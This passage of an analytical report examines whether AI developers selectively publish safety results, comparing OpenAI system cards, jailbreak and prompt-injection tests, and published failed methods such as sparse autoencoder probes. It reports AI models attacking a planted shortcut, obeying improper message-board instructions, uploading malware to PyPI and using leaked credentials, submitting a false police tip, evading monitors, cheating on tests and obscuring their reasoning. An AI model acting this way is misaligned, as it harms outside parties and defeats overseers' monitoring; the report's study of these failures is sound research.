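Some newer system cards report scores both with and without safeguards. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI searched automatically for a jailbreak that would work on many different requests, then tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. The model solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking turned off, 10.0% with it on, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Readers can see how much the safeguards helped against this attack, but not how well they would work against a different one.

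The figures for biology are harder to combine, because OpenAI tested each layer of protection separately. Its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most severe test prompts, and the monitoring system missed 5.2% of the high-risk material in another test set. About 0.3% of severe requests would get a dangerous answer if the two layers failed independently, but the figure could be as high as 5% if they tended to fail on the same requests. Testing both layers on the same prompts would show the combined failure rate.

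OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often its models caused harmful outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, with and without instructions about when to ask the user for approval. The models were given ambiguous tasks in simulated workplaces. The instructions reduced Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. If the card had given only the rates with the instructions, readers might have credited the instructions for Astra's low rate. In one category, data leaks, Astra did slightly worse with the instructions (4.5%) than without them (4.3%).

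Anthropic could make a similar comparison almost automatically. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards, so any test run on both versions would show what the extra safeguards add.

### Whether the scores support the conclusion

Readers also need to know what score would have worried the company. In 2025, critics complained that test reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the companies' conclusions that their models were safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and scored so high on a fourth that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, or too easy to tell strong models apart. OpenAI still placed o3 below its high-risk threshold without explaining why. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without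 human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model on three hacking exercises, two of which the earlier model had already passed.

The critics also thought that the companies underestimated what their models could do, for example by allowing only one attempt at each task. When Google DeepMind rescored a test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, its model's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. The first score had made the model look safer than it was, since a low score on this kind of test is reassuring. But Google DeepMind did the opposite of selective disclosure by publishing the correction even though it made the model look riskier.

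OpenAI has since addressed part of this criticism. In the GPT-5.6 card, it set a threshold for each of seven biology tests, often using experts' scores. On a virology test, for example, the threshold was 31%, roughly what the best fifth of experts achieve, and Sol scored 55.5%. The GPT-5.6 models passed the threshold on three of the four tests for OpenAI's "High" risk level and on none of the three for its "Critical" level, so OpenAI treated them as High. Readers can dispute a threshold, but they can see which results would have changed the conclusion. They usually still can't rerun the tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies routinely withhold the materials needed to do so.

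### Opacity is not selection

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, using 100 indicators on topics such as training data, how people use the model, and monitoring. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about training data and computing power.

The fall partly reflects changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers set stricter criteria for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI. But the scores of some companies already in the index also fell sharply. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18.

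A low score on the index shows that a company discloses little, not that it withholds bad results. A company that never discusses its training data loses points even if it hides no failed tests. Another could run 55 safety tests, leave out the five it did badly on, publish the other 50 in detail and score well. The index can't detect the omission because it covers only what companies publish.

Many reports on freely downloadable models give little detail about safety testing, and this seems to have little to do with the results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About 75% came with some safety information, but it was often a general warning that a developer could write whatever its tests had shown, such as that the model "may generate harmful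 content". These warnings didn't describe the test procedure or the failures observed.

Late and missing reports are harder to classify. Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card (a shorter kind of system card). It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a commitment it made at a 2024 summit. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

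People used Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks without knowing how it had done on safety tests, which is a good reason to object to the delay. But Google had said the full report would come with the final version, and outsiders can't tell whether Google would have published sooner if the results had been better. An investigator would need to check many releases to see whether reports came out later or were shorter when the results were worse.

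### What selection would look like in a system card

A missing test is the easiest sign of selective disclosure to notice. If a company reported a test for three models in a row and left it out for the fourth, the third model's score may help explain why. Dropping a test is reasonable if recent models score nearly 100% on it, because it has little left to measure. Dropping it is more suspicious if scores were mediocre or falling, especially if the company gives no reason.

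A new measure or a more lenient grader can also make a decline look like an improvement, unless the company rescores its older models the same way. A company might give exact figures for improvements and write only "comparable" for declines, much as some drug trial reports give full figures only for significant outcomes. Or it might compare a new model with whichever older one makes the new one look best.

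### Two OpenAI cards compared

OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a card for a revised version of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, came out in between. The July and September cards can be compared most directly on harmful requests, attacks, health, factual errors, alignment (whether the model does what people intend) and monitoring. The main changes in these areas were:

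| Change | Test or measure | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Two tests of prompt injection, called Connectors and Search and Function-Calling | Recent models had saturated them |
| Added | A fixed set of jailbreak prompts | To measure robustness to known jailbreaks |
| Added | Seven alignment tests | To better measure how models get around restrictions and deceive users |
| Added | A UK AI Security Institute test of attacks on outside software | Models had recently made such attacks |
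| Changed | Scores for harmful requests now cover a model's actions as well as its answers | None stated with the results |
| Changed | Categories of misbehavior in coding work, from 6 to 11 | To be more comprehensive |
| Removed after publication | A chart about models reasoning about how they will be graded | To reduce confusion |

The dropped tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI had good reason to call Connectors saturated, because all three GPT-5.6 models had resisted at least 99.9% of its attacks. It had less reason to say the same of Search and Function-Calling, where Sol had resisted only 91.0%. *GPT-5.6*, an outside review of the July card, also considered the models fully robust on the first test but not on the second. Astra may have scored close to 100% on the second test, which would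 justify calling it saturated, but OpenAI didn't give Astra's score when it announced the change.

The replacement tests make it less likely that OpenAI was hiding a weakness. In August, a month before dropping the old tests, it had added a test in which an AI system called GPT-Red invents the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and a larger share of attacks that came through tools and outside content. Astra resisted 99.79% of this second kind, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also published a less flattering result from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

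The added tests raise more doubts. Astra did better than Sol on all seven alignment tests, often by a wide margin. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a shortcut outside the permitted target. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the models came across improper instructions on a message board. Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did.

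Part of the difference may come from how OpenAI built the tests. It designed the hacking test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and repeatedly revised the message board to provoke misbehavior. The new jailbreak prompts came from AI systems that OpenAI had told to break its earlier models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail a different random 10% of prompts. If a company builds a test only from prompts the older model failed, the older model will fail all of them and the newer one about 10%, so the newer model will look ten times as safe.

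OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models were bound to do worse on the jailbreak prompts. It also took half of those prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training Astra, and built at least two of the alignment tests after training ended. These precautions make it less likely that Astra had learned the tests, but the comparison is still unfair to Sol.

Astra never misbehaved on three of OpenAI's seven tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, however, it attacked outside software in 60 of 499 simulated runs while trying to solve a hacking exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The results are compatible because the tests provoke different kinds of misbehavior, but readers who saw only OpenAI's tests would have been more confident in the model. OpenAI included the institute's findings in the same card as its own.

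There is little sign that OpenAI changed its scoring to make Astra look better. On HealthBench, a set of medical tests, the scores and long-answer penalties for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models are the same in both cards. The September table leaves out GPT-5.4, which scored 96.3 on one version of the test, compared with Astra's 95.5. But the table keeps GPT-5.5, which also scored slightly higher than Astra, so the omission hides very little.

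Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. This matters because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI gives no figure for Sol, explaining that Apollo couldn't see Sol's reasoning. In July, Apollo had reported 16% for Sol on other tests, so a direct comparison with Sol might have made the increase look larger.

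OpenAI listed the removed chart in a public change log, where outsiders could notice it, and added examples of the behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a similar log, which includes corrections to mislabeled charts. Companies that edit their cards without a log make it much harder to tell whether a result has been removed.

Both OpenAI cards contain plenty of bad news. A rough count can include each finding that a model did worse than an earlier one on a safety measure, and each time outsiders caught it misbehaving or got past its safeguards. By that standard, OpenAI reported ten unfavorable results in July. Compared with GPT-5.5, Sol:

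- went beyond what users had asked more often in coding work
- produced prohibited sexual content more often
- gave slightly more unsafe answers about biology
- was slightly worse at avoiding overwriting users' data
- reasoned more about how it would be graded
- had more control over its visible reasoning
- revealed less misbehavior in that reasoning on some tests
- took more sophisticated steps to avoid checks it expected, according to the UK AI Security Institute

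The institute also found jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and METR detected an unusually high rate of cheating on its tests.

The September card has at least eight such results in the areas compared. OpenAI reported that Astra's visible reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehavior, and that Astra had more control over that reasoning and could do more without it. Astra was also better at evading monitors when told to. In simulated coding work, it searched for credentials more often and showed more awareness of being tested. The other two results are Apollo's finding and the attacks on outside software.

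This is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI doesn't remove every unfavorable result from its cards. The cards also include results less dramatic than stories about misbehaving models, such as Astra's less revealing reasoning, which weakens a safeguard that OpenAI uses. But many of the jailbreaks were reported along with a fix. OpenAI said it fixed everything that four private testing organizations had found before launch, and the automated jailbreak's success rate had fallen to zero by the time the public heard of it. Fixing problems before disclosing them is good practice, but a company that feared bad press would do the same. The UK institute's result is less flattering to OpenAI, because the company also reported the institute's warning that further testing would probably find similar jailbreaks.

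OpenAI may not be typical, since it had the best record in the review by Bowen and colleagues. Even OpenAI's jailbreak results for Astra, which it credits to "new robustness safety training techniques", don't show how many other techniques it tried first or how well they worked. A developer could publish every test of every model it releases and still keep all its failed safety methods private.

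## Negative and embarrassing results that developers have published

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described at least one failed safety method in enough detail for outsiders to see what the researchers tried and how it fell short. In 2026 Anthropic also reported several cases in which Claude misbehaved on real computer systems and safeguards the company relied on had failed.

### A research program that Google DeepMind cut back

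In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders, a tool for understanding what happens inside models. They and many other researchers had put a lot of work into the tool. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can understand, such as violence or question marks. But nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found the right ones. The team therefore compared the autoencoders with a simpler tool on a practical task.

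The team compared two probes for detecting prompts in which a user wants help causing harm, even if a jailbreak disguises the request. The simpler one was a linear probe, which can use all of the model's activations. The other could use only a few autoencoder features. The team thought this restriction might help on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

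The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. Another 3,850 prompts came mostly from different sources and included jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. Some prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't separate the training prompts properly. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also did well on the similar prompts. But it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to have an advantage.

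The autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text rather than chatbot conversations, so the comparison might have been unfair. The team retrained them on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. Several variations on the retraining made little difference.

Part of the reason is probably that the autoencoder discarded information about harmful intent. An autoencoder can turn its features back into an approximate copy of the model's activations. In another test, a linear probe that used this copy did almost as well as before on familiar prompts, but its score fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

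The autoencoders did help find mistakes in the data. One of the best features for telling the two groups of prompts apart responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless group contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too, making the autoencoders look slightly worse by comparison.

The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Its own result alone wouldn't have led to that decision, but several outside groups had found similar problems at about the same time. Smith and colleagues didn't call the tool useless. They had tested only one task, and in hindsight they weren't sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have performed best on it.

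This was hard to concede, since the team had trained and released a large set of autoencoders for others to use. But no product depended on them, and the result came with good news about linear probes, which Google later adapted for Gemini. The team thought its findings on autoencoders weren't a good fit for a paper and published them as a series of informal notes. The later work on probes for Gemini did become a paper, and János Kramár is an author of both the notes and the paper. This single pair of publications is weak evidence that successes get the more polished format.

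### Methods that came from somebody else

OpenAI's negative result on training documents concerned a method that Tice and colleagues had proposed. OpenAI trained two versions of the model on their unchanged documents, using about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. The effect, described earlier, mostly faded in tests unlike the documents.

Even on questions that resembled the documents, the effect was smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In their experiments, models trained on text about bad AI chose the better action about 60% of the time, compared with about 75% for models trained on text about good AI. All three of OpenAI's versions scored much higher, and their scores were closer together.

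On every chat test, the two versions trained on documents did at least as well as the version trained on none, even when the documents were about AI behaving badly. The researchers had no good explanation. They suggested that training on any documents about the subject might help a model learn good behavior faster in later training. If so, the documents helped a little, but not for the reason that had made the method appealing.

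In the post, the researchers acknowledged several limits to the result. They had tried only one kind of document and inserted it after pretraining, though adding it earlier might have had a more lasting effect. They thought 340 million tokens might be too few. They also hadn't checked whether the documents made the models better at recognizing tests, which could make a model look better behaved than it is. They remained "excited" about related methods and hoped the post would prompt more research.

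OpenAI published all this within about three months of the paper by Tice and colleagues, soon enough to have saved other teams some work. The failure was also easier to report because the idea wasn't OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also published negative results in an earlier set of notes. Some of an autoencoder's features never become active, and Anthropic had proposed a technique called ghost grads to deal with them. The team found that this technique worked less well than an existing one, although a small change made it competitive. It also tried other suggestions from Anthropic and adopted only one. The team asked readers to treat the notes like ideas from a colleague at a lab meeting, not as research it would stake its reputation on.

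### Failed attempts inside a success story

*Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's article on training Claude with documents and stories, also describes a method that looked much better than it was. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on scenarios much like the ones in the test, which barely helped. They then gave the model extra instructions as it wrote the training examples, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed those instructions before training. The best version reduced the average rate of bad behavior on three tests from 22% to about 3%, and more data reduced it to about 1%.

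By that measure the problem was almost solved, but this kind of training didn't reduce misbehavior in a broader automated audit that covered situations unlike the training scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that it can make misbehavior harder to detect without making it much less common.

Anthropic had used these scenarios to train two models it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than some later models in situations unlike its training, so its blackmail rate alone made it look safer than it was.

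A set of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. With only 3 million tokens, it matched the result from about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios and did better on the broader audit. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of bad behavior rose to 19%.

This disclosure concerns a method in commercial use, but Anthropic published it in May 2026, after moving on to other training for its newer models. The failures also strengthen the article's argument by showing how much better the later methods were. The article doesn't show whether Anthropic would have published the failures if nothing had worked.

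Because both companies published their results, outsiders can also compare them. OpenAI's researchers wondered whether they had used too few documents, but Anthropic saw a significant improvement from just 14 million tokens of stories. Differences in later training may better explain why the results differed. OpenAI's models went on to practice mathematics, coding and reasoning, whereas Anthropic checked whether its effect lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior. An experiment that changed only the later training could test this explanation.

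### Failures of safeguards in use

Anthropic has also reported failures in models it was selling at the time. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the company said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, then its latest models, were more susceptible to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer, and that they had knowingly given small amounts of help toward making chemical weapons. Anthropic still judged the overall risk to be low but not negligible.

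On July 30, Anthropic disclosed more serious failures, in which Claude had attacked real systems during three cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were of a common type in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left Claude connected. Anthropic said the cases were closer to operational failures than to bad behavior by Claude, which had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was part of the simulation.

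On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue with the task, and that the company shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

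Anthropic also disclosed that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. In January, it had published a more reassuring study of those audits, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. The two findings are compatible, because the January study used models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly. But the audits' shortcoming came to light only after an accident, while the January result came from a planned experiment.

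The September report includes a test of whether Anthropic's other safeguards would have caught the three incidents. The filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, as would a new system that stops dangerous actions as they happen. A filter in its coding product would have blocked two. But new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the worst incident, because they also accepted Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation. Anthropic disclosed this weakness while saying it was still working on the problem.

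Some of this news came out well after the events. The September report added a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, had missed a set of records in which models had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, Anthropic also said that models had exploited various mistakes in the setup of its test environments, but had not compromised anything outside them.

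### Unintended actions on real websites

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of less severe behavior. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the names of the organizations involved and some details, partly at the organizations' request.

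The form that attracted the most attention was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two models it had trained on test-like scenarios, to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other actions but "did not rule out form submissions".

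The police learned of the tip on October 7, nearly 12 weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their records, marked as spam. They criticized the company for taking two months to report the incident and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

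The delay isn't necessarily selective, because a company can't disclose something it hasn't noticed. If Anthropic found the tip in late September, the main failure was in its monitoring. If it knew in July and would have told the police about a harmless submission sooner, the delay was selective. Either way, one of its safeguards fell short, as shown by its decision to turn off live internet access for all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

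Two weeks later, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), about tests that the UK AI Security Institute had run on Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the filters that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. The result therefore reflects the model's training rather than the full set of protections around a product.

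### Are failures of current safeguards the rarest kind?

The commercial incentives described earlier suggest that reports of failed safeguards in current use should be the rarest. The cases above don't fit that expectation:

| Publication | What fell short | Whose method, and its status | Format | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, earlier notes | Ghost grads | Anthropic's | Informal post | Within months of the proposal |
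| Smith and colleagues, 2025 | Sparse autoencoders | Own research, then cut back | Informal post | Around the time of similar outside results |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Training documents | Outside researchers' | Informal post | Within about three months of the original paper |
| Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026 | Training on test-like scenarios | Own, used in two released models, then replaced | Research blog | After the replacement was in use |
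| Anthropic, February 2026, reported by Axios | Safety training of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Own, in use | Company report | While they were its latest models |
| Anthropic, September 9, 2026 | Release audits and a monitor | Own, in use | Company report | Six weeks after the first disclosure |
| Anthropic, October 9, 2026 | Limits on Claude's actions, and monitoring | Own, in use inside the company | Company report | Nearly 12 weeks after the false tip |
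| Anthropic, October 23, 2026 | Training of Claude Mythos 5 | Own, in use, tested without the usual filters | Company report | 11 weeks after the institute's own report |

Half of these publications concern safeguards in use. Several cases described earlier also do, including the biology filters that were off for Anthropic's contractors and the Google DeepMind team's statement that its probes do little against attackers who adapt. The hypothesis looks wrong as a general claim about what developers published in 2026.

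The table isn't a random sample, though. All four reports about safeguards in use came from Anthropic, and a false tip in a murder case is much easier to find in the news than a disappointing training run. Other developers may fit the hypothesis better. OpenAI's cards contain unfavorable results about its current models, and Fortune says it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior in September.

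Outsiders also knew about many of the incidents already, or soon would have, so the companies could decide how much to explain but couldn't keep the incidents secret. The UK institute published its account of Mythos 5 on August 4, well before Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic had to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, and the police could then talk to reporters. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident on the German website only after outside researchers published a report on it.

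The evidence better supports a narrower hypothesis. Reports of a current safeguard failing are uncommon if we count only failures that the developer found in its own tests, without being prompted by an accident or an outsider, and published before fixing. Anthropic's February report seems to be a counterexample, since its results came from new tests of models on sale. The blind spot in Anthropic's monitors is a partial counterexample, because the company published it before fixing it but found it while investigating an accident.

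The rarest kind of result in the table is a method that the developer itself worked on but gave up before using it in a product. The post on sparse autoencoders is the only example, and Google DeepMind didn't give them up entirely. Such failures must be far more common than failures of safeguards in use, because a company relies on a limited number of safeguards but tries many ideas that it never adopts. Yet fewer of them appear in the table, so each one must be much less likely to be published. This fits the earlier argument that effort, more than embarrassment, keeps such failures unpublished. Another reason may be that nobody outside the company would notice their absence.

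Anthropic's research blog gives a similar impression. Judging by the titles and one-line summaries, about nine of the 19 items from January to July 2026 present a method or tool that works. Two are mainly about models behaving badly, including a set of case studies of models from several developers altering records or hiding changes to code. Three are about weaknesses in safety methods, such as the blind spots of AI monitors. The other five are benchmarks, theories and questions with no clearly good or bad result. Anthropic doesn't plainly report in any of the summaries that a method it had hoped to use didn't work. This rough count misses failures described inside longer articles, such as those in *Teaching Claude Why*.

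Some earlier posts on the blog are clear exceptions. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that ordinary safety training had failed to remove deceptive behavior that researchers had deliberately trained into models. That April, it described a jailbreak that worked on most large language models, including its own.

### How much remains unpublished

These examples show that developers don't suppress every failure, but they don't show what share of failures developers publish. Suppose a company has published all 20 of its successful methods and five failed ones, so 80% of its published methods worked. If those five are half of its failures, it has had ten failures, and two-thirds of all its methods worked. If they are 1% of its failures, it has had 500, and only about 4% of all its methods worked.

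A company that publishes more failures may have become more open, or it may have had more failures to publish. Anthropic's series of reports in the second half of 2026 probably reflects both. The company said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behavior, with criteria for what to report and when, and it had also just had several serious incidents.

The failures that developers publish may also differ from the ones they withhold. Those described here mostly involved other people's ideas, methods that already had a replacement, or incidents that outsiders knew about. A company could publish all of these and still withhold the fact that a current safeguard had failed a private test.

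METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and engaged in some form of deception. The list is useful for studying what can go wrong, but it can't show how often, because it contains only cases that became known.

Anthropic's September report does better on this point because it discloses how many records the company examined. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Outsiders still have to trust the search, and an AI model did most of the reading. They also have no comparable count of the safety methods that developers have tried.

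## What happens when outsiders retest published claims

If developers publish only their good results, those results will on average be partly due to luck. Independent testers won't have the same luck, so they should find smaller effects on average than the developers reported.

In an earlier example, a safeguard lowered the success rate of attacks by 2 percentage points, but the developer published only estimates above 3.3 points, which averaged 4.5. Outsiders who repeat this test and report every result will find 2 points on average, less than half the published figure. A single retest is weak evidence, because about one in ten would still come out above 4.5 by chance. If the safeguard's true effect were 6 points, retests would average only about 5% below the published estimates. So when a large, precisely measured effect shrinks sharply in a retest, the cause is probably something other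 than luck.

### Other reasons an effect can shrink

Outsiders seldom have the developer's model, so they test the method on another one, where it may actually work less well. They may also use harder tests, compare the method with a stronger alternative, or implement it badly. They tend to retest the most striking claims, whose measured effects would shrink somewhat on retesting even if the developer had published everything.

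A retester with enough access can tell most of these explanations apart:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the original | Repeat the same test on the same model with new prompts | The method's score falls |
| Different model | Run the outsiders' test on the original model | The effect returns |
| Harder test | Run the original test as well | The effect holds on the original test only |
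| Weak alternative in the original | Add a stronger alternative to the original test | The method's score holds, but its lead shrinks |
| Bad implementation | Use the developer's own code | The effect returns |

Repeating a developer's test with new prompts of the same kind is the best way to check whether a good result was luck, but outsiders can rarely do this without the developer's model. It also wouldn't reveal that a developer had tried a method on ten kinds of data and reported only the one where it did best, because new prompts of that kind would give the same good result. To discover this, outsiders have to try the method on many kinds of data. Harder tests matter a great deal in security, where published defenses against misuse often do worse when outsiders try hard to break them.

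Retests can confirm everything a selective developer has published. Suppose a company tests 100 methods thoroughly, finds that ten work, and publishes only those. Retests will confirm all ten, and outsiders still won't know about the other 90.

### Sparse autoencoders as classifiers

Sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's researchers later gave a lower priority, are a well-documented case. In 2023, Anthropic used one to split the activity of a very small model into thousands of features, many of which people could interpret. In 2024, it did the same with a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers made the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations by amplifying one feature. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also trained large autoencoders that year, and many researchers hoped the tool would let them find and control dangerous concepts inside a model.

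Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders make better probes. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. For each dataset, they trained five types of ordinary probe on the model's activations, and other probes on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. To imitate someone choosing a tool for a job, they picked whichever probe did best on one part of the data and scored it on another part. They then checked whether having the autoencoder probes to choose from improved the score.

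With plenty of training data, an autoencoder probe was the best pick for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding these probes to the options slightly lowered the average score. The team had expected autoencoders to help in harder conditions, so it also tested them with as few as two training examples, with one answer much rarer than the other, and with up to half of the examples mislabeled. Autoencoders gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

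The features often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test examples differed from the training examples. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Its score fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French.

Two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind, which had trained the autoencoders for the study's main model. The retest was therefore independent of Anthropic but not of Google DeepMind, for which the result was unwelcome.

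### How the early gains disappeared

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, say that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly fooled them at first. On some very noisy datasets, autoencoders seemed to have an advantage only because the team had picked the best probe by its score on the final test. The advantage disappeared when the team picked the probe using separate data.

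The team also thought that only autoencoders could reveal accidental patterns in a dataset. One dataset mixed human writing with ChatGPT text, and an autoencoder feature helped the team notice that the ChatGPT text ended with a period more often. Nanda then suggested running an ordinary probe on a large collection of other text to see what it responded to most. The probe responded most to punctuation, which revealed the same pattern.

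The third claim came from a developer, Anthropic, which reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't get that dataset, but they could examine the method. Their own probes had used only the last token of each text, and autoencoders won on 2.2% of the datasets. When they let the autoencoder probes use the whole text, as Anthropic had, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too. The counts are small, since these percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60.

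Anthropic also let its ordinary probes use the whole text, but by a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. Against such a weak alternative, a researcher who picked one dataset at random might have had a one-in-five chance of seeing autoencoders win, so Anthropic may have got its result without hiding anything. It may also have tried several datasets, which would raise the chance of at least one win to 67% with five tries, and reported the best, but there is no evidence that it did.

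The lead authors write that they "really wanted SAEs [sparse autoencoders] to win". If they had stopped before strengthening the ordinary probes, they would have published a favorable result in good faith, as many teams with no product to sell probably do.

One reader objected that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost to ordinary probes. The team had used the same layer of the model for every dataset, and had chosen it because ordinary probes did best there. When a layer has no clear feature for a concept, an ordinary probe can combine many weak clues, but a probe limited to a few features can't. Someone replied that this did favor ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. The reader also argued that people mainly want autoencoders for discovering concepts they didn't know to look for, which this study didn't test.

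### Sparse autoencoders for steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the other hope, that autoencoders could control a model. It used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes so that its answer includes some concept. The team, mostly at Stanford, took 500 concepts from lists of autoencoder features for each of two layers in two of Google's Gemma models. They gave the models ordinary instructions and had another language model give each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

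The team also measured how well each method could detect a concept in text, using the same scale as above. The average results included:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
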